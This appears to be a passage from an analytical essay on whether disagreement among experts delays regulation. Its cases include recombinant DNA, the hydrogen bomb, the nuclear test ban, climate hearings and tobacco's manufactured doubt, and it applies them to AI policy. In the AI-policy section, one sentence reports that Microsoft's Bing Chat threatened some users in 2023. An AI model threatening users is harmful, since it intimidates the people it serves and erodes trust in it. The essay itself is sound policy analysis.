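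The statement turned this into four levels of containment. Minimal containment meant ordinary hygiene, such as wearing a laboratory coat and not eating at the bench, while high containment meant air locks, showers and treatment of the exhaust air. Minimal containment was enough for joining DNA from bacteria known to exchange genes in nature. Copying fragments of primate DNA required at least moderate containment, because the fragments might contain hidden viruses. The statement asked scientists to defer the most dangerous experiments, which included cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms or DNA containing toxin genes. It also asked them not to grow more than ten litres of bacteria that could make harmful products.

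This was an incompletely theorised agreement. Biologists who thought the danger trivial could accept it because most research would resume and the rules could loosen later, while more worried colleagues could accept it because the most dangerous experiments would wait. Agreement also became easier when participants realised that they could engineer bacteria to survive poorly outside the laboratory. According to the statement's estimate, this could improve safety by many orders of magnitude. Like substitutes for CFCs, weakened bacteria reduced what people had to give up to agree.

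A narrow agenda also made agreement easier. The statement covers accidental harm to laboratory workers, the public and the environment. It makes no recommendations on biological weapons or on altering human genes, and it mentions large-scale use in industry, medicine and agriculture only as a possible source of serious problems later. These subjects could have divided participants for moral and political reasons that no containment scale would settle. Even on the narrower agenda, the geneticists James Watson and Joshua Lederberg argued against strict rules.

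In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American biomedical research, issued guidelines for recombinant DNA research. The encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference* describes them as modeled on the conference's guidelines, but notes that people still dispute the conference's broader implications. The NIH rules bound scientists who received its funding but not private companies. Congress considered broader legislation over the next few years but passed none.

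The NIH could act easily for reasons that had little to do with consensus. It already controlled the grants, scientists sat on its advisory committees, and no established biotechnology industry stood to lose money. Berg and colleagues note that national bodies in many countries were already writing codes of practice when the conference met, so some rules would probably have followed without it. The conference may have had more influence on the content of the rules than on whether they were introduced.

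Public disagreement among scientists did not always delay political action. In 1976, biologists from Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued on both sides before the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts. The council paused the riskier experiments, set up a citizens' board to study the matter, and in 1977 adopted an ordinance that applied to every laboratory in the city, whoever funded it. One city's response is weak evidence of how national governments would act.

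### The decision to build the hydrogen bomb

An atomic bomb releases energy by splitting heavy atoms. The hydrogen bomb, which American physicists called the "Super", would use an atomic explosion to fuse light atoms, and adding fuel could increase its power almost without limit. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb* describes how the American government then sought advice from the Atomic Energy Commission's General Advisory Committee, a panel of nuclear experts led by J. Robert Oppenheimer. The commission was the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons.

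The General Advisory Committee (1949) thought that a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but all eight members present opposed an all-out effort to build it. Six of them, including Oppenheimer, wanted the United States to renounce the Super unconditionally. They feared that it might become a weapon of genocide, and argued that the United States could retaliate against a Soviet Super with its existing atomic bombs. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called it "an evil thing considered in any light" but wanted to invite other nations to join a pledge against it. None of the eight opposed nuclear arms in general, and the same report recommended more work on battlefield atomic weapons and urgent studies of how to produce more fissile material.

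The committee wrote that its reasons came largely from the technical nature of the weapon, but the separate opinions at the end of the report depend on judgements about morality, world opinion and Soviet behaviour. Physicists have no special authority on these subjects, so an official could accept everything the committee said about fusion and still reject its advice.

Other experts wanted the hydrogen bomb. The physicists Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence lobbied for a major programme and found an ally in Lewis Strauss, a former banker on the Atomic Energy Commission. The commissioners disagreed among themselves, and told the president in a report reprinted in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949* that the question could not "be finally resolved within the Commission". The advisory committee met again in early December, and no member wished to change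 the October advice. On 31 January 1950 President Truman announced that he had directed the commission to continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb.

Truman decided three months after the committee reported, while the experts were still divided. This contradicts the idea that a split among experts makes a government wait. The case could still fit the claim if the claim covers only restraints, since the experts split and the government rejected the proposed restraint, a public commitment not to build the weapon. But the government was itself the developer, so rejecting restraint and going ahead were the same decision, and it had no neutral option of doing nothing.

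The Cold War explains the decision to build the hydrogen bomb better than the division among physicists does. York, in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, describes the Soviet-backed coup in Czechoslovakia, the blockade of Berlin and the Communist victory in China that preceded the decision. Jacobson and Stein (1966), in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, add that fear of a Soviet breakthrough became acute after the 1949 Soviet atomic test. Advocates of a new weapon could then argue that America had to stay ahead, without having to show that the weapon was valuable.

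Even a united profession might have lost the argument under that pressure. The government's own panel unanimously opposed a crash programme, and Truman overruled it. York, a physicist who had directed one of the two American weapons laboratories, later judged that the panel's opposition had been basically correct.

### The nuclear test ban

In the late 1950s governments faced growing public alarm about fallout from nuclear tests. The United States refused to negotiate a ban without a way to detect secret explosions, and President Eisenhower wanted scientists to agree on a detection method before diplomats began political talks. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, objected that technical experts could not solve political problems, but relented in May 1958, according to Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*. The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July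 to 21 August. Scientists from eight countries attended, though Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban* describes it as effectively a conference between the Soviet Union and the West.

Underground tests were the hardest to detect, because a seismograph records them much as it records earthquakes. The experts had to decide how many monitoring posts a worldwide system would need. Jacobson and Stein describe how they arrived at a number:

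- The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 posts. Western scientists estimated that these would identify 90% of underground explosions of 20 kilotons (equivalent to 20,000 tons of TNT), but only 5% of those of one kiloton.
- Two young Americans calculated that identifying 90% of one-kiloton explosions would take about 650 posts.
- The British physicist William Penney then presented a compromise of about 170 posts on land and several on ships. It could tell most earthquakes from explosions at five kilotons but few at one.

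The two sides settled on Penney's system within a week, at informal, unrecorded meetings. James Fisk, who led the American scientists, had asked Washington whether the risk was acceptable but could not get an assurance. The choice between 170 posts and 650 depended on how large a secret explosion a government could tolerate, a policy question that the scientists answered because nobody else had.

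Eisenhower responded promptly to the experts' agreement. On 22 August he offered to negotiate on the basis of their report and to suspend American tests for a year once talks began. In a statement published by the American Presidency Project, he said the experts' conclusion was all the more important because Soviet experts agreed with it. Negotiations opened on 31 October. Jacobson and Stein think the United States might never have taken part without an agreement of this kind, since its own agencies disagreed about a ban. This is strong evidence for the weak form of the claim, although the result was a negotiation and a temporary pause in testing, not a binding measure. The government also had other motives for calling in the experts, including hoping to reduce public pressure while it completed its summer tests.

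The experts had estimated that the system would be unable to distinguish 20 to 100 earthquakes a year from a five-kiloton explosion. They had based their estimates for underground tests on a single explosion, and more American tests that autumn produced weaker signals than they had expected. In January 1959 the United States told the Soviet delegation that the number of such earthquakes was at least ten times the experts' estimate. Teller, who opposed a ban, had asked colleagues to look for ways to hide a test. One of them, Albert Latter, calculated that exploding a bomb in a very large cavity could reduce the seismic signal by a factor of up to 300, so a 300-kiloton explosion might look like a one-kiloton explosion. Hans Bethe, a leading supporter of the ban, accepted that Latter was right.

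When scientists from both sides met again in late 1959, they disagreed along national lines about the instruments, Latter's theory and the statistics. Barth shows how much depended on small differences in method. From much the same explosions the Americans and the Soviets derived different formulas for the seismic magnitude M of an explosion of Y kilotons:

American: M = 3.65 + log Y

Soviet: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y

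For a 20-kiloton explosion, the American and Soviet formulas give similar magnitudes, 4.95 and 5.07. For a one-kiloton explosion, they give 3.65 and 4.2. Weak earthquakes are much more common than strong ones, so the American formula implied about 25,000 earthquakes a year at least as strong as a one-kiloton explosion, and the Soviet formula about 3,000. There was the least data on small explosions, which a cheating government would find easiest to hide.

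Barth found no instructions telling the American scientists to disagree, and no evidence that the Soviet scientists were insincere. Still, each scientist's position matched his nationality, even though the Americans differed widely over whether to have a ban. By Goldman's argument, each additional member of a delegation therefore added little evidence. By 1962, later tests suggested that the 1958 system could detect one-kiloton explosions in the volcanic rock the Americans had used, so Jacobson and Stein reject the charge that the original experts were too optimistic.

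Better seismology would not have been enough for a full ban, because the two sides also disagreed about who would run the monitoring posts. The New Zealand Press Association's *Deadlock at Geneva* reported that in February 1959 the Soviet delegation rejected international staffing even for posts in neutral countries such as India and Sweden. Soviet negotiators later described compulsory inspection as a cover for spying, a suspicion that agreement among scientists could not remove.

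The 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but allowed underground tests to continue. This avoided the question on which the experts had split. Each country would rely on its own instruments, so the treaty needed no shared network of monitoring posts. US officials accepted gaps in detection that they had refused to accept for underground tests. A year earlier, they had told the Senate that the United States had only a very limited ability to detect tests in space and could not detect very small atmospheric tests inside the Soviet Union.

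Senator Albert Gore proposed a partial ban in November 1958, nearly five years before governments signed one, so the delay was not due to a lack of the idea. Barth attributes the renewed effort to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, while Jacobson and Stein emphasise President Kennedy's personal interest and willingness to take risks. Teller urged the Senate to reject the final treaty, while other prominent scientists supported it. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. A binding measure therefore passed despite open disagreement among leading experts, which refutes the strong form of the claim.

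### Comparing the episodes

| Episode | What experts agreed on | Where they divided | What governments did | Best rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone, 1987 | Continued growth in CFC use would deplete ozone | Cause of the Antarctic hole | Signed a binding treaty and tightened it in 1990 | Substitutes made action cheap for its benefits |
| Climate, 1997–2001 | Human activity was influencing the climate | How much to cut and who should pay | Set limits at Kyoto, which the United States rejected | Higher costs and many more sources |
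| Recombinant DNA, 1974–76 | Containment should match the estimated risk | Size of the risk | The NIH bound the researchers it funded | A funder with existing powers and no established industry |
| Hydrogen bomb, 1949–50 | The official advisers opposed a crash programme | Teller, Lawrence and others wanted one | Truman ordered the work to continue | The Soviet test and the Cold War |
| Test ban, 1958–63 | A detection system, in 1958 | Underground detection, from 1959 | Banned all tests except those underground | The missile crisis and Kennedy's leadership |

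Counting the cases in this table would not show how often expert consensus leads to action, because the cases are famous for their outcomes. Montreal and Asilomar are known for expert agreement that led to rules, and climate policy and the hydrogen bomb for warnings that were ignored. In an essay for the Cultural Cognition Project, Kahan calls the general mistake "selecting on the dependent variable". A researcher who looks only at cases with a certain outcome misses those where the supposed cause was present but the outcome did not follow. Kahan was writing about public conflict over science, which he thinks is rare compared with the many issues on which citizens accept the evidence without dispute.

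Studying only the cases in which governments acted can be misleading. Suppose experts agree on 80 of 100 issues, and governments act on half of all issues whether or not experts agree. Governments will then act on 40 issues with consensus and 10 without. Someone who studies only those 50 issues will find consensus in 80% of them and may conclude that it causes action, although in this example it makes no difference. They will miss the 40 issues on which experts agreed and governments did nothing, which historians have less reason to write about.

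A better test would start with a list of technologies on which experts had advised governments, chosen without regard to what the governments then did. Comparisons within a single episode avoid part of the problem. In the 1980s, Britain and the United States had the same ozone science but responded differently, and that difference does not depend on how the episode ended.

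## How disagreement lets officials wait

Governments have sometimes acted while experts disagreed, but disagreement may make delay easier for officials who have other reasons to wait. They can choose an expert who supports them, commission another study, or expect less blame for doing nothing. Opponents of a measure can also use the dispute to block it. The evidence for these effects is uneven, and much of it comes from American environmental policy.

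### Choosing a convenient expert

In *How science makes environmental controversies worse*, Sarewitz (2004) argues that a complex problem nearly always gives officials a choice of experts. Researchers in different fields study different parts of the problem, and each field produces sound findings. There is no neutral way to combine these findings, so people with different values can each assemble a scientifically respectable case. Sarewitz calls this an "excess of objectivity". In his view, controversies last because there are too many relevant facts, and further research may give both sides more material.

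Climate policy was his main example. When he wrote, models suggested that warming would make extreme weather more frequent, but records for the past century did not clearly show an increase. Natural hazard researchers attributed the rising cost of storms and floods mainly to population, wealth and where people built. Officials who wanted to cut emissions could accurately cite the modellers, and those who preferred better land-use planning could do the same with the hazard researchers.

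Scientists can also draw opposite conclusions from a single report. In the 1990s oceanographers planned to measure global warming by timing sound waves across the ocean, and biologists feared the noise would harm whales. The National Research Council, which advises the American government, could neither confirm the harm nor rule it out. The oceanographers took its report as permission to go ahead, and the biologists took it as support for their objections. Sarewitz suggests that a scientist's training affects which risks seem important, in which case disagreement would continue even if nobody had a financial interest.

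An official may not need a dissenting scientist to justify waiting. In *Intractable Debate*, Meyer (2006) compared three US congressional hearings on climate change. Senator James Inhofe organised the latest, in 2005, and the witnesses included the novelist Michael Crichton, who had just published a thriller about an environmental conspiracy. Crichton argued that good science must be verifiable and replicable, and that climate models might never meet this standard. Richard Benedick, who had negotiated the ozone treaty, was among those who replied that peer review was the proper test. Since the committee could call a novelist as an expert, it could have heard a dissenter even if all climate scientists had agreed.

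No one knows how often officials choose experts this way. The state and local policymakers in Nathan Lee's experiment moved towards established findings even when the findings were unwelcome to their party, which suggests that many officials do not simply look for support. Some may get one-sided advice without intending to. The consultant who wrote *Expert Disagreement* used to ask his clients' experts for their opponents' best arguments, and the experts thought the question unfair surprisingly often.

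### Less blame for doing nothing

An official who ignores unanimous advice has little defence if a disaster follows, but if the experts were divided, the official can say that nobody knew. Sarewitz similarly argues that as long as a debate stays technical, politicians can say they are waiting for more research. Without that excuse, he says, they would have to justify inaction by their own values and interests.

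Voters might accept disagreement as an excuse for waiting. *Expert Disagreement* describes a 2015 survey experiment that asked people why experts disagree. Those with little education tended to blame incompetence, and those who felt well informed usually blamed bias. Only the most educated and cognitively able participants thought experts disagreed mainly because the subject was complex and unpredictable. People who consider the experts incompetent or biased are unlikely to punish a politician for ignoring them. Koehler's results also suggest that voters might accept the excuse, because participants who read opposing comments were less likely to think experts agreed enough to guide policy.

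None of this research measured blame. To test it directly, researchers could describe a disaster to participants, tell some that experts had agreed beforehand and others that they had disagreed, and ask how much they blamed an official who did nothing. The result is hard to predict because a divided panel includes experts who gave a warning. After a disaster, journalists will look for those experts and ask why the official sided with the others.

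There is better evidence that officials can decide under uncertainty when they want to. At the earliest of Meyer's hearings, in 1991, the government climate modeller Jerry Mahlman told members of Congress that all their decisions seemed to involve at least as much uncertainty as this one. Sarewitz notes that American leaders reformed welfare and invaded Iraq without accurate predictions of the results. Scientific uncertainty may therefore have given members a respectable reason for a delay they wanted anyway.

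### Asking for another study

At each of Meyer's three hearings, in 1991, 1995 and 2005, the witnesses disagreed about how serious climate change was but agreed that more research was needed.

In 1991 the witnesses agreed on more research for different reasons. Mahlman was confident in his forecasts and wanted to make them more detailed. Richard Lindzen, a sceptical meteorologist, expected better theory and models to show that warming was not much of a problem. This was an incompletely theorised agreement like the one biologists reached at Asilomar, except that it required nothing of anyone outside science. The witnesses also agreed that the models of the time could not guide policy, but that useful information would arrive within about ten years. Congressman Don Ritter did not want to "put the policy cart before the science horse". His colleague George Brown objected in writing that scientific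 uncertainty had become a synonym for inaction, but he was absent and nobody took up the point.

By 1995 some witnesses thought policy options were available. Robert Watson, representing the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, said governments would still have to choose among them under considerable uncertainty. Patrick Michaels, a climate researcher, disputed the models and claimed that a minority of scientists had been suppressed. The 2005 hearing stalled over models in much the same way, although climate science had advanced substantially since 1991.

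Meyer admits that he chose the hearings "somewhat haphazardly", and he did not test whether they affected any law. The 1991 hearing was about research priorities, so a call for research is unsurprising. Members who opposed emission limits because of their cost would probably have done so without the witnesses. The hearings do show that a request for more research can satisfy experts who agree on almost nothing else, and that it can be repeated for fourteen years.

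Scientists may have their own reasons for promising that research will reduce uncertainty. Sarewitz served on a climate science panel of the National Research Council, whose advice Congress was funding. The panel's draft report said there was no guarantee that further research would soon reduce uncertainty. Reviewers objected twice, and the panel learned that the Council would not publish the report unless it removed the passage. The final version omitted it and dropped the word "uncertainties" from the title. This is one participant's account.

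Research can also increase uncertainty. At Yucca Mountain in Nevada, where the US Department of Energy planned to bury nuclear waste, safety depended on how quickly water moved through the rock. For more than a decade, the department's scientists put the rate at 0.1 to 1 millimetre a year. The department then drilled a tunnel and found traces of Cold War bomb tests 300 metres down, which meant some water had travelled that far in less than 50 years. Seven outside experts later gave a range of 1 to 30 millimetres a year. The study was worth doing because the earlier confidence was misplaced. But an official who had promised to decide once the range narrowed would have waited longer.

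### Blocking a measure and passing it

A bill in the US Congress normally needs approval from a committee and then the full membership in each chamber, followed by the president's signature. Suppose it has an 80% chance at each of these five stages, and that the stages are independent. Its chance of becoming law is

0.8⁵ ≈ 33%

If a dispute among experts lowers the chance at each stage to 70%, the bill's overall chance of passing falls to about 17%. A modest loss of support at each stage halves its chances because the bill has to pass all five. A bill that easily passes one chamber will often do well in the other, so the stages are not independent and the true effect is probably smaller.

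Opponents of a new law also have less to prove than its supporters. According to *Expert Disagreement*, the two main positions in the climate controversy are "yes" and "maybe", rather than "yes" and "no". Supporters have to persuade people that the danger is real, but opponents can succeed by persuading them that it is uncertain.

Yucca Mountain gives some support to the idea that procedure matters more than the amount of disagreement. In July 2002, after uncertainty about the site had grown, President Bush signed a congressional resolution that let the Energy Department apply for a construction licence. Sarewitz attributes this to the Republican Party's hold on national power, but Democrats controlled the Senate at the time. A 1982 law had set Congress a deadline and protected the resolution from the usual delaying tactics, which may explain the outcome better than Republican power does.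 A later administration abandoned the project, so the repository never opened.

Disagreement among experts helps whoever prefers what happens if officials wait. Where a company needs a licence before it can sell a product, as with new medicines, experts' doubts delay the product rather than new regulation. Disagreement about AI safety favours developers only as long as they can release a system without permission.

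### Whether experts stand in for a dispute about values

Sarewitz explains the delay differently. He thinks the parties want different things and experts argue about facts on their behalf. If he is right, no finding will end the dispute, and officials who wait for one will wait indefinitely. He proposes, half playfully, a "quiet period" in which anyone who makes a scientific claim in public debate must also state the values and interests behind it.

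Genetically modified food fits this explanation well. World Trade Organization rules allow countries to restrict it only on scientific evidence of risk, so opponents have to argue that it is risky. But in surveys that Sarewitz cites, majorities in many European countries said they would not buy such food even if it were safe, environmentally friendly and cheaper. *Scientific Controversies as Proxy Politics*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, describes a similar dispute at a food cooperative in Indiana. The cooperative's biologist members shared most of the other members' environmental views but resented the idea that genetic modification was anti-environmental. The author, a philosopher on the cooperative's board, concluded that the wider controversy was about whether food production should be organised as a business.

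Sarewitz also points to the 2000 American presidential election, which depended on the count in Florida. The certified margin was 537 votes, and more than 175,000 ballots went uncounted because they appeared to show no vote or too many. A newspaper's unofficial recount found that either candidate could have won, depending on the criteria. The courts ended the dispute in 36 days and the country broadly accepted the new president, although nobody had established the true count. Sarewitz infers that politics can settle a question that technical experts could not.

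The comparison is imperfect because a court can make someone president whatever the true vote count was, but it cannot make a waste site dry or an AI system safe. When the consequences depend on the facts, officials can follow a legitimate procedure, state their values openly and still cause a disaster.

The direction of cause and effect is also in doubt. In 1985 American seismologists gave a 95% chance that a moderate earthquake would strike a thinly populated stretch of the San Andreas fault by 1993. Their profession endorsed the forecast, but no such earthquake had occurred by the end of 2003. Sarewitz thinks a similar forecast for San Francisco would have met far more scrutiny, and that the experts would have expressed less certainty. He cites a 1986 work by Collingridge and Reeve for the principle that people tolerate claims of certainty more easily when little is at stake. If that is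 right, an expensive measure can cause both disagreement and inaction, because the interests it threatens will fund critics of the science and lobby against the law. Sarewitz also notes Shackley and Wynne's contrary suggestion that scientists admit uncertainty more freely when their work has no use in policy.

One way to separate the two kinds of dispute is to ask whether the parties would still disagree if they accepted the same facts. Many European opponents of genetically modified food apparently would. It is less clear whether people who disagree about catastrophic AI risk would, since people who value human survival equally can differ enormously over how likely a catastrophe is.

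### When disagreement justifies waiting

Suppose half the experts put the chance of a disaster at 0.1% and the other half put it at 20%. The disaster would cause a loss of 100. A measure that costs 1 would remove a fifth of the risk. If the probability of disaster is p, the expected benefit of the measure is

0.2 × 100 × p = 20p

The measure is worth its cost if 20p is greater than 1, that is, if p is above 5%. Everyone in this example agrees about the loss, the cost and how well the measure works, so they disagree only about p.

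An official who wants a single figure needs a rule for opinion pooling, which combines several experts' probabilities into one. Averaging 0.1% and 20% gives 10.05%. Another common rule averages the logarithms of the odds. The odds here are 1 to 999 and 1 to 4, so the pooled odds are 1 to √(999 × 4), or about 1 to 63, which is a probability of about 1.6%.

| Estimate the official uses | Probability of disaster | Expected benefit | Decision at a cost of 1 |
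|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical half only | 0.1% | 0.02 | Wait |
| Average of the log odds | 1.6% | 0.3 | Wait |
| Average of the probabilities | 10.05% | 2.0 | Act |
| Worried half only | 20% | 4.0 | Act |

The experts' estimates do not change from row to row, so the policy depends on how the official combines them. Averaging the probabilities makes sense if only one camp is right and the official thinks each is equally likely to be. An advantage of averaging the log odds is that if new evidence doubles every expert's odds, the pooled odds also double, which is not generally true when the probabilities are averaged.

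Averaging the probabilities gives the worried camp more influence, while averaging the log odds gives the sceptics more. If the sceptics lowered their estimate from 0.1% to 0.001%, the average of the probabilities would stay at about 10%, but the average of the log odds would fall to about 0.16%. Hardly anyone could say what evidence separates those two sceptical estimates, yet the log-odds result depends heavily on which one is used. Weighting the camps unequally does not remove the problem. The measure passes if the worried camp gets about a quarter of the weight when probabilities are averaged, but that camp needs about 72% when log odds are averaged.

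Even an official who would act on today's estimates may do better to wait if waiting brings information. Suppose the official thinks the two camps are equally likely to be right. Acting now has an expected benefit of 2.01 and a cost of 1, for a net gain of 1.01. But suppose a study could reveal which camp is right before any harm occurs. The official would then adopt the measure only if the worried camp were right, for a gain of 4 − 1 = 3, so the expected gain from waiting is half of 3, or 1.5. Waiting is better because it gives the official an even chance of avoiding the cost of a nearly useless measure.

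Delay usually has a cost, however. The disaster may happen during the study, or the measure may work less well once companies have built their products. If waiting loses a fraction d of the measure's benefit, the expected gain from waiting becomes

½ × [4(1 − d) − 1] = 1.5 − 2d

This falls below 1.01 once d exceeds about a quarter. The study may also fail to settle the question. If delay loses a tenth of the benefit, waiting is worthwhile only if the study has at least a 41% chance of settling it. The congressional witnesses of 1991 would have promised a higher chance, but Congress was still hearing the same argument fourteen years later.

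Irreversible harm strengthens the case for acting early. If a disaster kills millions of people or permanently ends human control, no later measure can repair the damage, and the only evidence that convinces everybody may be the disaster itself. But a measure can also do irreversible harm. A ban might destroy an industry that would not return after repeal, which is a reason to learn more first. The case for acting early is stronger when a government can easily drop the measure. If the official could repeal the measure after the study and recover 60% of its cost whenever the sceptics proved right, acting now would be better if delay lost more than a tenth of the benefit, rather than more than a quarter.

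### How much evidence should come before AI rules

In September 2024, while a California bill on advanced AI models awaited the governor's decision, seventeen researchers argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024) for policy that would promote innovation while reducing AI's risks. In the version that Stanford RegLab published, they warn that significant legislation may do more harm than good if lawmakers do not clearly understand the risks. They recommend better research on those risks, more transparency about how companies build AI, monitoring of harm after release, new defences, and less fragmentation among researchers. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, observed that many people calling for "evidence-based" policy already doubted that AI could cause a catastrophe, and interpreted their calls as implying that governments should leave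 AI alone until they knew more.

Even an official who accepts the danger needs evidence about whether a measure works. If the measure in the example removed only a twentieth of the risk, it would be worth its cost only above a probability of 20%, so it would just break even by the estimate of the worried half of the experts. A rule aimed at the wrong models or the wrong stage of development could do worse by using up political support that a better rule will need.

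*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) replies that demanding strong evidence before any regulation makes the evidence harder to get. Companies hold much of the relevant information and have reasons to keep it private. In February 2023, for example, Microsoft released a chatbot, Bing Chat, that threatened some users. The company fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down dangers, because opponents can use the documents in court. The record will also lack harms that are hard to measure or have never happened before, just as the space shuttle Challenger had completed nine successful launches before it exploded.

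Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that limited knowledge can justify postponing substantive rules, but think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because those rules produce the missing knowledge. They list fifteen process measures, including registration of advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine, while the United States and Britain each had only one, a government institute that studies AI.

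In the example's terms, an official who adopts such a rule can act and learn at the same time. The rule makes a study more likely to succeed and costs far less than a ban.

Part of the reply is weaker. Casper and colleagues compare recent statements about AI with statements by defenders of tobacco and fossil fuels, and ask readers to guess which is which. The resemblance is real, but the comparison uses cases in which the warnings proved correct, so it is weak evidence about whether the present warning is true. How companies deliberately create doubt is a separate question. Casper and colleagues also complain that five of the seventeen researchers had not disclosed ties to companies, which is a good reason to check the researchers' argument carefully but does not refute it.

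A defender of the original position could also question how small the burden of process rules is. Casper and colleagues call the downside of registration "practically negligible", since some companies would only do unnecessary paperwork. But a small developer might find independent assessments much harder to afford than a large one would, giving established companies an advantage. Information that a government collects can also lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues accept this but answer that officials would then be responding to evidence, as the other side says it wants.

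The two groups have since moved closer. In July 2025 all seventeen researchers, with three others, recommended that governments require major AI companies to disclose more about their safety practices, and that the law protect outsiders who test models in good faith. They also acknowledged that the tobacco industry had used inconclusive studies to delay regulation. They still differ from Casper and colleagues over when such duties should apply. Casper and colleagues defend thresholds based on a model's cost or the computation used to train it, at least until governments can evaluate risks directly, while the larger group warns against relying entirely on such measures.

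Arvind Narayanan, one of the seventeen, and his fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor make a more radical argument in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They would object to the example above because it starts with probabilities. There are no past cases of extinction by AI from which to estimate the risk, as insurers do with car accidents. Nor is there a physical theory comparable to the one that lets astronomers extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to rare large ones. Forecasters are left with personal judgement, which varies widely. In a forecasting tournament held in late 2022, the middle half of AI experts' estimates of extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, while the median among people with a strong record in general forecasting was 0.38%. Few participants changed their minds, despite months of argument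 and cash incentives.

A forecaster's past record cannot reliably show whether they exaggerate tiny risks either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. It would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% confident that the first would score better on one standard scoring method, and about a trillion on another. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not restrict AI development based on such estimates, because a state that limits people's freedom owes them a justification they can reasonably accept.

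But an official who refuses to use a probability still has to decide. Anyone who accepts the costs and benefits in the example but rejects the measure is acting as if the risk were below 5%, and has no better evidence for that figure than others have for 20%. A commenter on the essay similarly objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be confident in their claim that restrictions are unnecessary and likely to increase the risk.

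They answer that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict freedom. That principle of government is defensible, but it is a value judgement, not a finding about AI. *Scientific Controversies as Proxy Politics* explains how such judgements affect standards of evidence. In a dispute over past temperatures, two critics of mainstream climate science concentrated on avoiding false alarms, while the climate scientists who answered them tried to balance false alarms against missed dangers. Issues in Science and Technology suggests that each side chose its standard partly by which mistake it considered worse. A person who fears needless restrictions on AI will likewise ask for more evidence than one who fears extinction, even if they agree on everything researchers have observed.

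Narayanan and Kapoor still want policies that suit a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. In the example, both halves of the experts would accept a measure that cost less than 0.02 and reject one that cost more than 4, so their disagreement about the probability matters only for measures between those figures. That wide range probably includes most serious restrictions on AI companies, while many reporting duties may fall near the bottom of it or below. The commenter adds a condition that the essay leaves out: the policies should also be adequate if the risk is high, since a measure can cost little enough for everyone to accept and still remove very little danger.

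For costlier measures, the researchers who wrote in July 2025 suggest that governments decide in advance what they will do if particular evidence appears, a practice taken from fiscal, climate and disaster policy. People can agree on the response even if they disagree about when the evidence will appear, or whether it will. This would make it harder for an official to ask for one more study after the result comes in. People could still disagree about whether the condition had been met, as the American and Soviet scientists who counted earthquakes in 1959 did.

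## How interested parties create or enlarge disagreement

Manufactured doubt is disagreement created or enlarged by parties who gain from delay. The best-documented case is the tobacco industry. In December 1953, after an experiment in which cigarette tar gave mice cancer, the heads of six American tobacco companies agreed to respond with research of their own. They set up a committee under the geneticist C. C. Little, which in 1954 sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet stressing findings favourable to the industry. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway used documents from later lawsuits to show that the companies' own researchers had already linked smoking to disease. Fossil fuel interests later used similar methods on acid rain and global warming. ExxonMobil publicly questioned climate science while its own scientists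 confirmed it.

It is harder to show that the tobacco campaign delayed regulation, because governments might have moved slowly anyway. Smoking was common even among doctors and legislators, and the companies gave money to politicians. In *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) built a mathematical model to isolate the effect of propaganda. They could add or remove a propagandist and keep everything else the same.

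### Misleading people with genuine results

In the model, scientists compare an established treatment, A, with a new one, B. They know that A works half the time. B is slightly better, but the scientists don't know whether it is better or worse than A by that small margin. Those who think B is probably better test it, share their results with colleagues and revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Policymakers run no trials but hear from some of the scientists. They start out doubting B, giving it on average a 25% chance of being better. The propagandist sees every result and passes on to the policymakers only those that make B look worse.

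Suppose B works 55% of the time, the alternative hypothesis is 45%, and 20 scientists each try B on ten patients. Each success multiplies the odds in favour of B by 0.55/0.45, or 11/9, and each failure divides them by the same amount. A policymaker who hears from ten of the scientists will on average learn of 55 successes and 45 failures, a surplus of ten successes. The odds therefore rise by a factor of

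(11/9)¹⁰ ≈ 7.4

and someone who began at 25% now puts the probability that B is better at about 71%.

About 26% of ten-patient trials produce fewer than five successes by chance, so the propagandist can expect to find about five such results among the 20. Together, those five trials contain about 16 more failures than successes, which divides the policymaker's odds by about 24 and lowers their confidence to about 9%. Every result was genuine, and the policymaker would have been about 95% confident had they seen all 20 trials and heard nothing from the propagandist.

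Some of the propagandist's effect comes from repetition, because the policymaker had already heard some of these results from the scientists. A policymaker who recognised and ignored the repeats would end at about 34%. Weatherall and colleagues also found that the propagandist had less influence without this double counting, though the general pattern remained. In their simulations, which ran for many rounds, policymakers could become almost certain that B was worse while the scientists all came to believe it was better.

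Several conditions change the propagandist's chances:

- **Sample size.** With 100 patients in each trial instead of ten, the share of misleading results falls from 26% to about 13%. With 1,000 patients it is below one in a thousand, and the propagandist has almost nothing to pass on.
- **Number of scientists.** More scientists produce more misleading results. If there were 40 instead of 20 and the policymaker still listened to ten, the policymaker's belief in B would fall below 1%.
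- **Number of scientists consulted.** In the example, the policymaker has to hear from about 16 of the 20 before the scientists outweigh the propagandist.
- **Length of the debate.** When the propagandist is winning, a longer debate gives more time to mislead.

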